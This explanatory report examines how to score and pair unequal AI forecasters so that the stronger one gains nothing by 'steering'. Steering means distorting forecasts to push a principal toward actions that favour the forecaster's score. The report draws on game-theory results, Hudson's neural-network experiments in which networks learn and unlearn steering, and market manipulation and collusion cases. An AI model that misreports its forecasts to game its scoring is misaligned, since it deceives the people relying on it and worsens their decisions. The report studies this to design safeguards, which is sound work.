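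A weaker predictor that understood this incentive would copy less readily. But the principal can't tell from the forecasts alone whether a revision was justified. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite sequence of forecasts could come from two honest, rational people with suitable evidence, unless one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree.

Sharing reasons could be more useful than repeatedly reporting numbers. Osipov and Osipov propose a play-money market with a chat, designed to reward participants for sharing their evidence directly. If a stronger medical system explained that two of a patient's drugs are dangerous together, a weaker one might be able to confirm this from the patient's chart and correct its forecast. But under a zero-sum score, the stronger system would lose its advantage by explaining, so the principal would have to reward the explanation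 separately.

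## Can an observer tell which predictor is stronger without worse decisions?

An observer can usually tell which of two probability forecasters is stronger without changing any decisions, but only for actions that the principal takes. In the two-action example, the true chances of success are 80% and 50%, and the weaker predictor reports 75% and 10%. If the principal always takes action 1, the record reveals only the weaker predictor's 5-point error on that action. A predictor that reported 75% and an accurate 50% would leave the same record.

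The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a record favours one predictor over another. It is the probability the first predictor's forecasts gave to everything that happened, divided by the probability the second's forecasts gave. Its logarithm is the first predictor's total zero-sum log score. On action 1, an honest stronger predictor gains 0.007 per case on average, so a ratio of 20 to 1 in its favour would take about 430 cases. On action 2, it gains 0.511 per case, so the same ratio would take about six. But the principal would get 1.8 fewer good outcomes on average by taking action 2 six times instead of action 1.

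### Comparing two forecasters

It is hard to test a forecaster without a rival. *On Comparison Of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) describes Sandroni's result that someone who knows nothing can, by randomizing their forecasts, pass any test that a true expert is sure to pass. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that adding a second forecaster who knows the truth reverses this result.

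For example, suppose the chance of rain each day is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. A forecaster who always says 50% looks accurate, because it rains on half the days. A rival who knows each day's chance outscores that forecaster by 0.368 a day on average under the log score, so after about eight days the evidence typically favours the rival by 20 to 1.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test picks whichever forecaster gave the higher probability to what happened. It needs no forecasts about hypothetical events, and it reaches any desired precision within a fixed time unless the two forecasters make nearly the same forecasts. But it can pick a winner on weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 60% chance on the first day, the other gives it 100%, it rains, and their forecasts are identical from then on. The test permanently ranks the second forecaster higher, although the evidence favours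 it by only 1.67 to 1.

*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) instead converts the likelihood ratio into a degree of confidence, which would be 62.5% here. The paper proves that this is essentially the only test that treats both forecasters alike and meets two other conditions. One limits how likely a forecaster with the correct model is to be ranked far below its rival. The other requires that a forecaster have some chance of being ranked higher when an event happens that it considered much more likely than its rival did. The test only compares the forecasters, so the one it favours can still be wrong. If a coin is fair and the forecasters put the chance of heads at 60% and 10%, the test eventually favours the first.

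Kavaler and Smorodinsky also show that for any desired precision there is a fixed number K such that, with high probability, either the test settles on the informed forecaster or the two forecasts were close in all but K periods. The test can therefore remain undecided if the principal takes only actions on which two predictors nearly agree, however much they disagree about other actions.

In *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), Feinberg and Stewart check each forecaster's accuracy separately for each combination of forecasts. For example, they would group the days on which one forecaster gave a 40% chance of rain and the other gave 70%, and see how often it rained. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes this test whatever the others do.

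Steering can't easily make the weaker predictor look stronger. If the stronger predictor knows the true probabilities and reports them, a standard inequality implies that the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever favouring its rival by 20 to 1. This holds whichever actions the principal takes, as long as the principal chooses them using only information the stronger predictor already has.

### Judging agents by their choices

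The problem is harder when agents choose actions without forecasting the results. Babichenko uses the example of a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. In each round of the model, a decision-maker and an adviser each name an option. The decision-maker's option takes effect, and an observer sees both choices but only that option's payoff. One agent knows everything the other does, plus something that can change the best choice. The observer doesn't know which agent knows more or what information either has.

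If both agents only name the option they think best, the observer may never learn which agent is stronger. In one of Babichenko's examples, a safe option yields 2 and a risky one yields 3 or 1, so the risky one is better if its chance of yielding 3 is above 50%. The table shows the agents' estimates of that chance in two possible worlds. Each row occurs a third of the time.

| What the observer sees | Estimates if the adviser knows more (decision-maker, adviser) | Estimates if the decision-maker knows more (decision-maker, adviser) |
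|---|---|---|
| Both name the safe option | 40%, 0% | 40%, 40% |
| Decision-maker names safe, adviser names risky | 40%, 80% | 40%, 60% |
| Both name the risky option, which pays 3 in 80% of cases | 80%, 80% | 80%, 60% |

When the agents disagree, the adviser is right in the first world and the decision-maker is right in the second. But the decision-maker chooses the safe option in both worlds, so the observer never learns how the risky option would have turned out.

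Babichenko then assumes that each agent cares only about being judged the better informed, and studies "scoring tests", which assign a number to each combination of choice, advice and payoff and average these numbers over all rounds. The test selects the decision-maker if the average is positive and the adviser if it is negative. If the average is zero, the test selects the agent its designer chose in advance to win ties. The test identifies the better-informed agent if that agent can always ensure that it is selected.

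### Simultaneous choices: identification at a price

Babichenko proves that a scoring test can identify the better-informed agent if both choose at the same time. With two options, the decision-maker's score is the payoff if the adviser named the same option, and the negative of the payoff otherwise. The decision-maker therefore tries to match the adviser, who tries to avoid a match. To avoid being exploited, the decision-maker must choose each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected payoff.

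An added calculation with the safe and risky options shows how this reveals who knows more. If the risky option will pay 3, the decision-maker should choose the safe one 60% of the time. If the risky option will pay 1, it should choose the safe one only a third of the time. Suppose the two payoffs are equally likely and only the adviser knows which it will be. The decision-maker can't follow both plans. It does best by choosing the safe option 60% of the time, which loses 0.4 per round on average. If only the decision-maker knows the payoff, it can ignore this knowledge and average zero by choosing each option half the time. Zero is enough because the decision-maker wins ties. In a version of the test with a fixed number of rounds, the chance of a mistake shrinks rapidly once there are enough rounds.

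However, the test gives both agents a reason to name bad options. In the example, the informed adviser wins by naming the risky option when it knows that option will yield only 1. If both agents know that one option yields 9 and the other yields 1, the decision-maker chooses the better one only 10% of the time, for an average payoff of 1.8.

Babichenko proves that every scoring test has this problem to some degree. With two options and simultaneous choices, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed agent and guarantee the decision-maker more than half of the payoff achievable with that agent's information, and the decision-maker could get half by tossing a coin.

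The proof starts with two requirements for such a test. First, equally informed agents must tie, because otherwise the favoured one could win even when its rival knew very slightly more. Second, the decision-maker's behaviour must depend on which option is best, because otherwise an ignorant decision-maker could go undetected by behaving the same way. Together, these requirements force the decision-maker to randomize. The odds that it chooses the safe option over the risky one are then a linear function of the chance that the risky option yields a high reward.

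For example, suppose the safe option pays 100 and the risky one pays either 1,000,000 or 1. If the risky option has a 1% chance of paying 1,000,000, it is worth about 10,000 on average. To get more than about half of that, the decision-maker must choose it at least about half the time. The probability of choosing the safe option can't rise much as the chance of the 1,000,000 payoff falls from 1% to zero, because it follows a straight line, and a steep line would make it negative at higher chances. So even when the risky option is certain to pay 1, the decision-maker must still choose it almost half the time, and gets about 51 on average instead of 100.

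This limit applies only to tests that treat every round alike. Babichenko also describes a test that almost always bases its verdict on the agents' performance in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. With a small probability, it instead makes the decision-maker's chance of selection depend on the payoffs in the other rounds, which gives the decision-maker a reason to choose well in them. This test can identify the better-informed agent with a probability as close to one as desired, without reducing the long-run average payoff. But it is slow, because only 100 of the first 10,000 rounds count as tests.

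### Does it matter who moves first?

If one agent sees the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test can identify the better-informed agent in general, even if the observer accepts bad decisions. When both options are uncertain, the test would have to depend on which option is better, but the observer sees only one option's payoff each round.

When the choice is between a safe option and a risky project that the decision-maker can accept or reject, an observer can tell which predictor is better informed if the adviser moves first. Babichenko's test gives the decision-maker a score of zero for rejecting the project. If the decision-maker accepts, its score is the amount by which the adviser's recommendation turned out worse than the alternative, which is negative if the recommendation turned out better. The adviser wins ties. A better-informed adviser gives the best advice it can,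 so the decision-maker can't gain by accepting. A better-informed decision-maker accepts the project only when it knows that the advice is wrong.

This also leads to bad decisions. In a constructed example, the safe option pays 2, and the project has a 60% chance of paying 3 and a 40% chance of paying 1. Only the decision-maker knows which amount the project will pay. The adviser does best by always recommending the project, since that advice is wrong less often. The decision-maker then rejects every project that would pay 3 and accepts every one that pays 1, to show that the advice was wrong. Its average payoff is 1.6. It could have averaged 2.6 by using its information to accept only the projects that pay 3, and 2.2 by accepting every project without information.

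If the decision-maker moves first, even this special case becomes impossible. A less informed decision-maker can reject every project, and the adviser then cannot prove that any of them would have succeeded. A test could penalize rejection, but if it never penalizes acceptance, the decision-maker accepts every project whatever it knows. If the test also penalizes some result of acceptance, then when both agents know that this result is coming, the adviser can win despite knowing no more than the decision-maker.

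### What carries over to competing predictors?

Babichenko's impossibility results depend on the agents only naming options. He notes that a test can identify the stronger agent if both also forecast the chosen option's payoff and the test compares their squared errors. The test would have to award ties to the adviser, because a less informed decision-maker could otherwise force ties by repeatedly choosing an option whose payoff both can forecast perfectly.

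The competing predictors in Hudson's method already give such forecasts, and neither makes the decision. They are rewarded for their scores rather than for being judged better informed. The one-half limit therefore doesn't apply to them. Babichenko's results assume that both agents reason correctly from their evidence, so the results don't cover differences in skill. The likelihood ratio can compare forecasters regardless of why one is more accurate.

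But his work does show how a contest to look better informed can distort decisions. Even with forecasts, a better-informed decision-maker proves itself by choosing an option that its rival misjudges. The same incentive leads a stronger predictor to steer. In the two-action example, the stronger predictor gains 0.353 per case by steering under the optimistic rule, so its record would favour it by 20 to 1 after about nine cases. If it were honest, the principal would take action 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 430 cases. A developer who promised to keep whichever predictor first proved itself stronger would therefore give the stronger predictor another reason to steer.

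Babichenko also points out that if the agents take turns making the decisions, an observer can compare their payoffs, which rewards good choices as well. For predictors, however, the reward would then depend on what the principal values, and Hudson's symmetric score was designed to avoid that dependence.

The principal could instead measure more of the gaps by sometimes taking an action that doesn't look best. Hudson proves that, with equally informed predictors, the principal can limit these experiments to actions it would be willing to try if it knew the truth, and still give predictors a strict incentive to be honest about those actions. The principal would then never have to try a catastrophic action, so the gap for such actions would stay unmeasured.

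Judging predictors by their untested forecasts, for instance by trusting the one with the better reputation when they disagree, can give the stronger one a reason to be dishonest. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) models two experts who each receive private evidence about a yes-or-no question and answer at the same time. Each wants a better reputation than the other. Honesty is an equilibrium if their initial reputations are equal, but not if the reputations are very different and the principal is unlikely to learn the true answer, because the stronger expert then gains by contradicting its own evidence.

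An added calculation shows why. Suppose the principal thinks the stronger expert has an 80% chance of being infallible and the weaker one 40%, and that an expert who isn't infallible is right 70% of the time. If the principal never learns the answer, agreement raises these estimates to 84% and 48%, while disagreement lowers them to 66% and 11%. Disagreement therefore widens the stronger expert's lead from 40 points to 55. The stronger expert expects its rival to have similar evidence, so it can usually create a disagreement by giving the answer it believes is wrong. Forecasts for actions that aren't taken never get checked, so a principal who used them to judge predictors would create the same incentive.

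## What do experiments and prediction markets show?

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring by training neural networks on a simulated decision problem. The scoring kept the networks from learning to steer outcomes, but neither competitor had a lasting advantage, so evidence about unequal competitors has to come from prediction markets. These markets are only partly comparable because some traders can influence the outcome directly.

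### Training networks that could steer

In the simulation, a principal chooses among eight actions, each of which can lead to any of eight outcomes. Eight variables describe the situation. A neural network with random weights determines how likely each outcome is, given the situation and the action. The principal has randomly generated preferences and combines forecasts as under the optimistic rule, but it chooses by softmax, which gives every action some chance of being chosen and gives better-looking actions a higher chance.

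A second network learns to forecast the outcomes and receives the log score. Ordinary training would only adjust its forecasts to fit what happened. Hudson deliberately added an incentive to steer by letting each adjustment also account for how the forecasts would change the principal's choice. The network could then raise its score by making the principal favour actions on which it scored well.

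Hudson compared three versions. In the first, the network received its own score. In the second, it competed against an identical copy of itself, which stayed fixed during each adjustment. The third used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same network. Each forecast was then scored against the other. All three versions used dropout during training, so dropout alone could not explain any difference between them.

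Competing against an identical copy may seem pointless, because the two scores are always equal. To see why it works, let P(a) be the chance that the principal takes action a, and let s₁(a) and s₂(a) be the two competitors' expected scores on that action. The first competitor's expected zero-sum score is the sum, over all eight actions, of

P(a) × [s₁(a) − s₂(a)].

The network can try to raise this total by steering, which changes P(a), or by forecasting better, which raises s₁(a). Against an identical copy, the bracket is zero, so a small change in P(a) gains nothing. A better forecast still helps, because the frozen copy's score doesn't rise with it.

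In Hudson's training curves, the network with no competitor was the most accurate on the actions the principal took, because it had influenced the principal to take predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point the principal's utility stopped rising. Accuracy and utility kept improving under both zero-sum versions, and their advantage over the version with no competitor was statistically significant. Since the principal's preferences were random, the size of the utility gain is weak evidence of how much steering would harm the principal in a real decision.

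Steering also reinforced itself, because the less accurate the network's forecast for an action was, the more the network gained by keeping the principal away from that action. It then had little incentive to improve the forecast if a more accurate one would have made the action more attractive.

Hudson found no major changes after switching to the mean rule or the Brier score, sampling more than two forecasts, or training the network on historical data first. The results also held when the principal chose only among actions with above-median expected utility.

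### Can a network unlearn steering?

A second experiment began with a network that had already learned to steer. Hudson continued its training against an identical copy, with two dropout versions, or with the ordinary score but with adjustments that no longer took account of the principal's choice. The identical copy and the ordinary score gave similar results, as the formula predicts. The dropout versions reduced steering faster and further, and raised the principal's utility more. Their advantage was statistically significant over the ordinary score but not over the identical copy.

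Whether a model can unlearn steering matters because it might already steer outcomes by the time developers apply zero-sum scoring. In a comment on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a forum post about this research, Hudson doubts that training a model only on data its forecasts can't affect could produce the right incentives for cases where its forecasts can affect the outcome. Hudson suggests that later training might remove the steering if the model optimizes only for its current forecast.

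The December 2024 version of Hudson's paper suggests that unlearning was faster because dropout caused the principal to take a wider range of actions during training. The 2025 version instead gives the explanation described earlier, that the more accurate copy has an incentive to get its action chosen. Both explanations are presented as speculation, and the two could both be partly right, since an incentive to get neglected actions chosen would also widen the range of actions taken.

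Which explanation is right matters for unequal predictors. If variety caused the result, a principal who experimented more might have achieved it with identical copies. If the incentive caused it, the same incentive that helped here also draws a stronger predictor toward its rival's mistakes. Hudson didn't run the comparison that would separate the two explanations.

### Did the experiments test unequal predictors?

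Hudson's paper says the experiments showed that different information does not lead to dishonesty. The project's report on Manifund also says that private information made no difference in the simulation, but it describes dropout versions of one model as having identical information. These versions disagreed because dropout had randomly switched off different parts of the network, and neither was better on average.

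In a constructed example, an action has a 50% chance of success, and each version is equally likely to forecast 50% or 30%, independently of the other. Under the Brier score, the first version has an expected lead of 0.04 a quarter of the time, trails by the same amount a quarter of the time, and otherwise ties. Its average lead is zero, so if training encourages it to promote the action in one round, training tends to discourage this in another. If one predictor always forecast 50% and its rival always forecast 30%, the first would have an expected lead of 0.04 every time, and training could steadily reinforce steering toward that action.

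The experiments therefore show that zero-sum scoring still works when equally good forecasters disagree at random, but not what happens when one forecaster has more information or is more capable than the other. An experimenter could test this by hiding some of the eight variables from one network, or training it for less time, and keeping that same network weaker throughout.

The softmax principal would not have prevented steering in such a test. In the earlier two-action example, the true chances of success are 80% and 50%, and the weaker predictor reports 75% and 10%. Suppose the principal uses the optimistic forecasts, and each 10-point lead multiplies an action's odds of being chosen by about 2.7. An added calculation with the log score gives the following results.

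| Stronger predictor's reports (action 1, action 2) | Chance that the principal takes action 2 | Stronger predictor's expected zero-sum score | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.50 (honest) | 5% | 0.031 | 79% |
| 0.75, 0.77 | 55% | 0.186 | 64% |

Steering multiplies the stronger predictor's expected score by six, so a network trained against a fixed weaker rival would have something to learn.

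No one appears to have published an independent replication of Hudson's experiments or a test with models that remain unequal. The 2026 experiments by Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, described earlier, used the same model for every expert. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, mentions zero-sum scoring only briefly, as a potential solution.

### When forecasters can change the outcome

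Economists distinguish price manipulation, in which traders distort a price to influence decisions based on it, from outcome manipulation, in which they act on the event itself. Steering resembles price manipulation. Hudson's method assumes that predictors can't engage in outcome manipulation, since their reports affect the outcome only through the principal's choice of action.

Without that assumption, a zero-sum score works like a bet. In the two-action example, suppose both predictors report honestly and the principal takes action 2. The stronger predictor reported a 50% chance of success and its rival 10%, so the stronger predictor's zero-sum log score is +1.609 if the action succeeds and −0.588 if it fails. It would therefore gain from secretly helping the action succeed, while its rival would gain if the action failed. Equally informed, honest predictors have no such stake in the outcome,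 because their forecasts match.

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) analyses whether such opposed efforts cancel out when employees bet on whether their company will finish a project on time. The employees start with different beliefs but interpret new evidence in the same way, and the market price reveals everyone's private evidence. Each can work to raise or lower the project's chances, and each extra bit of effort is more burdensome than the last. The model also assumes that employees' aversion to risk does not depend on their wealth, and that each ignores their own effect on the price.

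Employees who bet on success then help the project, while those who bet against it do harm. For each of them, the marginal cost of the effort they choose equals

(own belief − market price) / risk aversion,

so the employee whose belief is further from the price works harder. Suppose two equally risk-averse employees end up believing that the project has a 50% and a 10% chance. The market price in this model is then 25%. The optimist is 25 points from the price and the pessimist only 15, so if the cost of effort rises with its square, the optimist works five thirds as hard. Three quarters of their combined effort cancels out, and the rest raises the project's chances.

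With two such employees, the net effect always moves the price toward 50% but never past it, whereas a lone predictor would want to move it away from 50%. Each employee expects to gain from betting against the other, but they waste the effort that cancels out. The company learns from the price, but the market also changes the project's chances, for better or worse. Ottaviani and Sørensen leave open whether the company gains overall.

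### When forecasters can cooperate

Two traders who can influence the outcome may do better by working together. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, models two traders, Alice and Bob, who each receive a private yes-or-no signal and later cast votes that decide the outcome. The model was inspired by markets in which students bet on the ratings that students would give their instructors. Before voting, Alice and then Bob can each trade once in a market of the kind Hanson designed, which opens at 50%. Bob might not trade, in which case he votes according to his signal. Anyone who trades votes to make a profit.

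Under the log score, Alice can raise the price to 80% and vote yes. Bob sees the price, infers her vote, raises the price to 100% and votes yes too. Alice earns 0.470 and Bob 0.223, so she gets about 68% of the total. If she raised the price above 80%, Bob would earn more by voting no and moving the price to 50%, so she stops at 80%, which leaves him just enough profit to keep cooperating. Under the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score here, her share rises to 75%.

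The operator who funds the market pays for these profits, and anyone who relies on the vote loses the information it should have provided. The final price is perfectly accurate only because the traders made the outcome match it. A good forecasting record therefore doesn't rule out that the forecasters influenced the outcome.

Alice stops colluding only if Bob is very likely to stay away. In two worked examples with the log score, the probability must be above 83% in one and 96% in the other. Her price then reflects her honest expectation of the votes, and observers can usually work out her private signal from it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014), an earlier account of the model, studies two traders as a worst case, because one person has little influence on something like a large election.

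A zero-sum score would remove the profit that Alice and Bob share, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other. Hudson concluded that pairing traders in this way would make decision markets efficient, but called the result trivial because a principal who can get honest forecasts from paired experts has little need for a market.

### A manipulated Bitcoin contract

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, study a trader whose advantage is influence rather than knowledge. In their model, a contract pays $1 if an asset's closing price is above a set level. One trader knows the asset's true value, while others trade it at random. The manipulator doesn't know the value, but she holds the contract and can buy the asset just before the close. Market makers, who offer to buy and sell at quoted prices, know how often the manipulator takes part but can't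 tell who is trading.

The manipulator buys the asset only if its price has moved against her contract. Any late purchase might be hers, so market makers raise the price less in response. Ordinary buyers of the contract lose because a late recovery in the asset's price is now less likely to make the contract pay. In one example, they pay 50 cents for a contract with a 47% chance of paying $1. The manipulator and the market maker who sells the contract both gain. The asset's closing price also becomes less informative.

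Dai and colleagues then examine a real contract, which the prediction market Polymarket launched on February 12, 2026. It paid $1 if Bitcoin's price did not fall over a five-minute period. After the launch, net buying or selling of Bitcoin in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50% on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was still priced near even odds, when a small push could decide the outcome. About a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds in these close cases, and about a tenth in others.

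The paper classifies the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In those periods, when late trades went against a side that the market gave at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time. In other periods, such favourites lost only 1% of the time. The table shows total profits and losses up to April 8.

| Traders | Accounts | Periods classified as manipulated | Other periods |
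|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

These profits are weaker evidence than they look, because Dai and colleagues use profits in the periods they classify as manipulated to identify the suspected manipulators. They do not observe traders' intentions, and market makers might trade Bitcoin only to offset the risk of contracts they have sold. Dai and colleagues reply that such trades would build up gradually, and that a nearly decided contract leaves almost no risk to offset.

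A rule change provides better evidence. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which from August 14 covered the last 60 seconds. Trades in the final ten seconds could then move the settlement price only a sixth as much, and the unusual late trading largely disappeared. The same method identified 921 suspected manipulators who had earned $7.4 million in manipulated periods during the 79 days before the change. They earned $8,000 in the 79 days from August 14. Accounts selected for past profits would probably have earned less later anyway, but that wouldn't explain why the late trading largely disappeared too.

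The suspected manipulators roughly broke even in other periods, so they don't seem to have been better at forecasting Bitcoin. They apparently profited by making other people's forecasts wrong. A contract that costs 10 cents and pays $1 a third of the time pays, on average, more than three times its price. Similarly, a stronger predictor gains most where its rival is confidently mistaken. The opportunity persisted despite competition among more than 240,000 accounts.

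The market makers lost money in the manipulated periods, although the model predicts that they would gain. They kept their losses small by withdrawing most of their offers near the close when the outcome was still uncertain. A weaker predictor under a zero-sum score can't protect itself this way if it must forecast every action, even when it knows its rival has an advantage.

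## How should unequal AI forecasters be paired or scored?

Two AI forecasters make a safe pair if neither is much better than the other at predicting the outcome of any action the principal might take. The best current systems have similar average accuracy and often make similar forecasts. But systems with similar averages can still differ greatly in accuracy on particular actions, so a principal may need a way to shrink these gaps or make them irrelevant.

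### How unequal are current AI forecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

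The wider field of AI forecasters is much less equal. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI bots with ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, a gap that was not statistically significant, but a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. Much of the inequality may come from the software around the models, such as tools for finding evidence. After its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers and concluded that choices about this software matter much more when everyone uses frontier models.

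Leading models differ little in how they forecast football matches. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' average Brier penalties ranged only from 0.506 to 0.546. The correlation between two models' forecasts averaged 0.943, and the average of all seven forecasts scored just 0.0047 better than the typical model. That improvement equals the forecasts' mean squared distance from their average, so it measures how much the models disagreed. By this report's calculation from that figure, two of the models typically differed by about six percentage points per outcome.

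Older models disagreed far more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation is high partly because all three errors are calculated from the same outcome, so the forecasts themselves could still be far apart. Two forecasters who independently guessed 40% or 60% for every toss of a fair coin would have an error correlation of 0.96. Spiro's accuracy figures imply that any two of the three models typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points. Under the Brier score, two honest predictors that far apart would each expect to beat the other by 0.06 to 0.09.

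Shared errors are partly an advantage in zero-sum scoring because they create no gap between the two predictors, though they are a drawback when combining forecasts because averaging can't remove them. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study of more than 300 language models in which errors were most strongly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even across developers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings. Leading models may therefore be better matched than weaker ones, although neither would correct the mistakes they share. An AI model and a prediction market would be less alike, since *TimeSeek* (2026) finds correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of their errors.

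Models also differ in how well they detect gaps in their own knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer to a factual question. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, even though Astra ranked second for factual accuracy. In late October the rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first on the same test in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The test doesn't ask for probabilities about future events. If the same habit extends to forecasting, a model that guesses confidently would offer a rival the largest log-score gaps, and it would have no reason to resist when the rival steers outcomes toward mistakes it can't detect.

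### Why is equal average accuracy not enough?

Two predictors can have the same average accuracy but differ widely on individual actions. Suppose predictor A is exactly right about action 1 and off by 20 percentage points on action 2, while predictor B is the reverse. If both actions count equally, their average Brier penalties are the same. But each predictor's penalty is 0.04 lower than the other's on the action it predicts correctly, which gives it an incentive to favor that action.

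A large difference in average accuracy can also be harmless. If a weaker predictor's forecasts were off by exactly 20 percentage points for every action, a perfect rival would lead by 0.04 whichever action was chosen, so it would have no reason to steer.

Real rankings shift in this way, partly by chance. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), six models forecast every match of the 2026 football World Cup and earned between 717 and 786 of 1,664 possible points. Seed came fifth in the first half of the tournament, 42 points behind Claude. Subtracting the first-half scores from the totals puts Seed first in the second half, three points ahead of Claude.

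The principal therefore needs small gaps on every action it might choose, including those it would choose only because of a false report. Under the loss bound for the optimistic rule, a principal who can tolerate a loss of 10 percentage points would need the weaker predictor's errors on two actions, the best one and the one its rival wants, to total no more than 10 points.

Most benchmarks can't establish this, because they test forecasts of what will happen, while the principal needs to know what would happen under each action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on them. Its experts thought models were still behind top superforecasters and expected gradual improvement. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which a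 researcher can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. The same method could measure the gap between two predictors on every available action, although gaps in a game may differ from those in a hospital.

### Two copies of one model

The simplest way to avoid a gap is to use the same model twice. If both copies receive the same input, they have the same evidence and skill, so neither can predict the outcome of any action better than the other. The developer trains only one model, which keeps the cost low. The method works only if each copy treats the other's report as fixed, instead of reasoning that both will report the same thing.

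The main weakness of pairing copies is that they share every blind spot. If a model wrongly gives a dangerous operation a 90% chance of success, its copy does too, and the hospital gets no warning. Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for steering in this case but doesn't improve the forecast.

Copies of one model can still disagree by chance because of random sampling, differences in what they retrieve, and small irregularities in the computation that developers generally can't switch off (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*). This variation gives neither copy a lasting advantage. But a copy that happens to find a decisive document has private information about that case, so the developer should collect the evidence once and give it to both.

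Hudson used dropout to make versions of a predictor disagree, and they unlearned steering faster than identical copies did. Another proposal is to create disagreement by altering the inputs. For example, a system that predicts film ratings from 1,000 of a user's past ratings could compete against a copy of itself, with ten of those ratings changed at random for each. The objection is that a small change in the input can cause a sudden jump in the forecast, and predictors that expect such jumps will distort their reports.

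In a constructed example, the model gives a user an 80% chance of enjoying a certain film, but 20% if the altered ratings suggest that the user dislikes horror. This happens with one altered input in ten. A copy whose ratings don't suggest this dislike expects its rival to report 20% a tenth of the time. If it treats its own 80% forecast as correct, it expects an average Brier lead of 0.036 on this film and none on a film whose forecast is the same for every altered input, so it has a reason to steer the user toward the first film. If a copy's ratings do suggest the dislike, its best forecast is above 20%, because the alterations may have created that impression.

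### Training two models together

Two different models might stay evenly matched if they start at a similar level and train against each other. Whenever one becomes worse than the other at predicting the outcomes of some kind of action, its losses train it to improve there. Steering can speed this up by leading the principal to take actions that the weaker predictor misjudges, because the outcomes then reveal the mistake.

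In the two-action example, the true chances of success are 80% and 50%, and the weaker predictor reports 75% and 10%. Suppose the weaker predictor treats its 10% estimate like a record of one success in ten cases and updates it after each outcome. If the stronger predictor steers the principal to action 2 six times and three of those cases succeed, the weaker predictor's estimate rises to 25%, and the log-score gap on action 2 falls from 0.511 to 0.144. Under the optimistic rule, the stronger predictor loses 0.158 by exaggerating enough to steer, so steering no longer benefits it. Over those six cases, the principal gets an average of 1.8 fewer successes than it would have with action 1.

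A principal can't safely learn this way about an action that might be catastrophic. With thousands of actions, it would need many such lessons, unless what the weaker predictor learned about one action also improved its forecasts for others.

Training also can't supply evidence that one model never receives, or give a small model abilities that only a larger one can acquire. It may not converge, and we don't know how large an initial gap it could close. Training a second model from scratch would roughly double the cost, though sharing many parameters between the two models could reduce this.

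### Giving both the same evidence

If the hospital sends the overnight blood results to both systems, they no longer have unequal information. Sharing evidence may be one of the easiest ways to make a pair more equal, since the software used to find evidence seems to matter so much.

Models given the same research can still make different forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues researched 113 questions in advance and gave the same material to five models. The models' average scores were within a few points of each other, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, but Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting differed more from the others.

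Those differences are useful to a principal who averages forecasts. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score of the best five-forecast team by about 1.7 points, more than leaving out any other model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable, and leaving out either lowered it by less than 0.1 points. Under a zero-sum score, however, the interchangeable models would probably make the safer pair, because each would have fewer of the other's mistakes to exploit. The principal may therefore have to choose between a pair that makes up for each other's errors and a pair with little incentive to steer outcomes.

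Some evidence is hard to share between predictors. Each model has knowledge from its training data, and privacy rules may keep a patient's records from one developer's system. The principal could instead withhold the evidence from both predictors, but would then decide with less information. In the earlier example with safe and risky actions, withholding it would lower the chance of success from 75% to 60%.

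### Handicapping the stronger predictor

Steering doesn't change if a developer tries to even the contest by subtracting a fixed number of points from the stronger predictor's score. In the two-action example, the stronger predictor leads by 0.007 on action 1 and 0.511 on action 2. If the developer subtracts 0.25 from its score on both actions, the predictor still gains 0.504 more from action 2 than from action 1.

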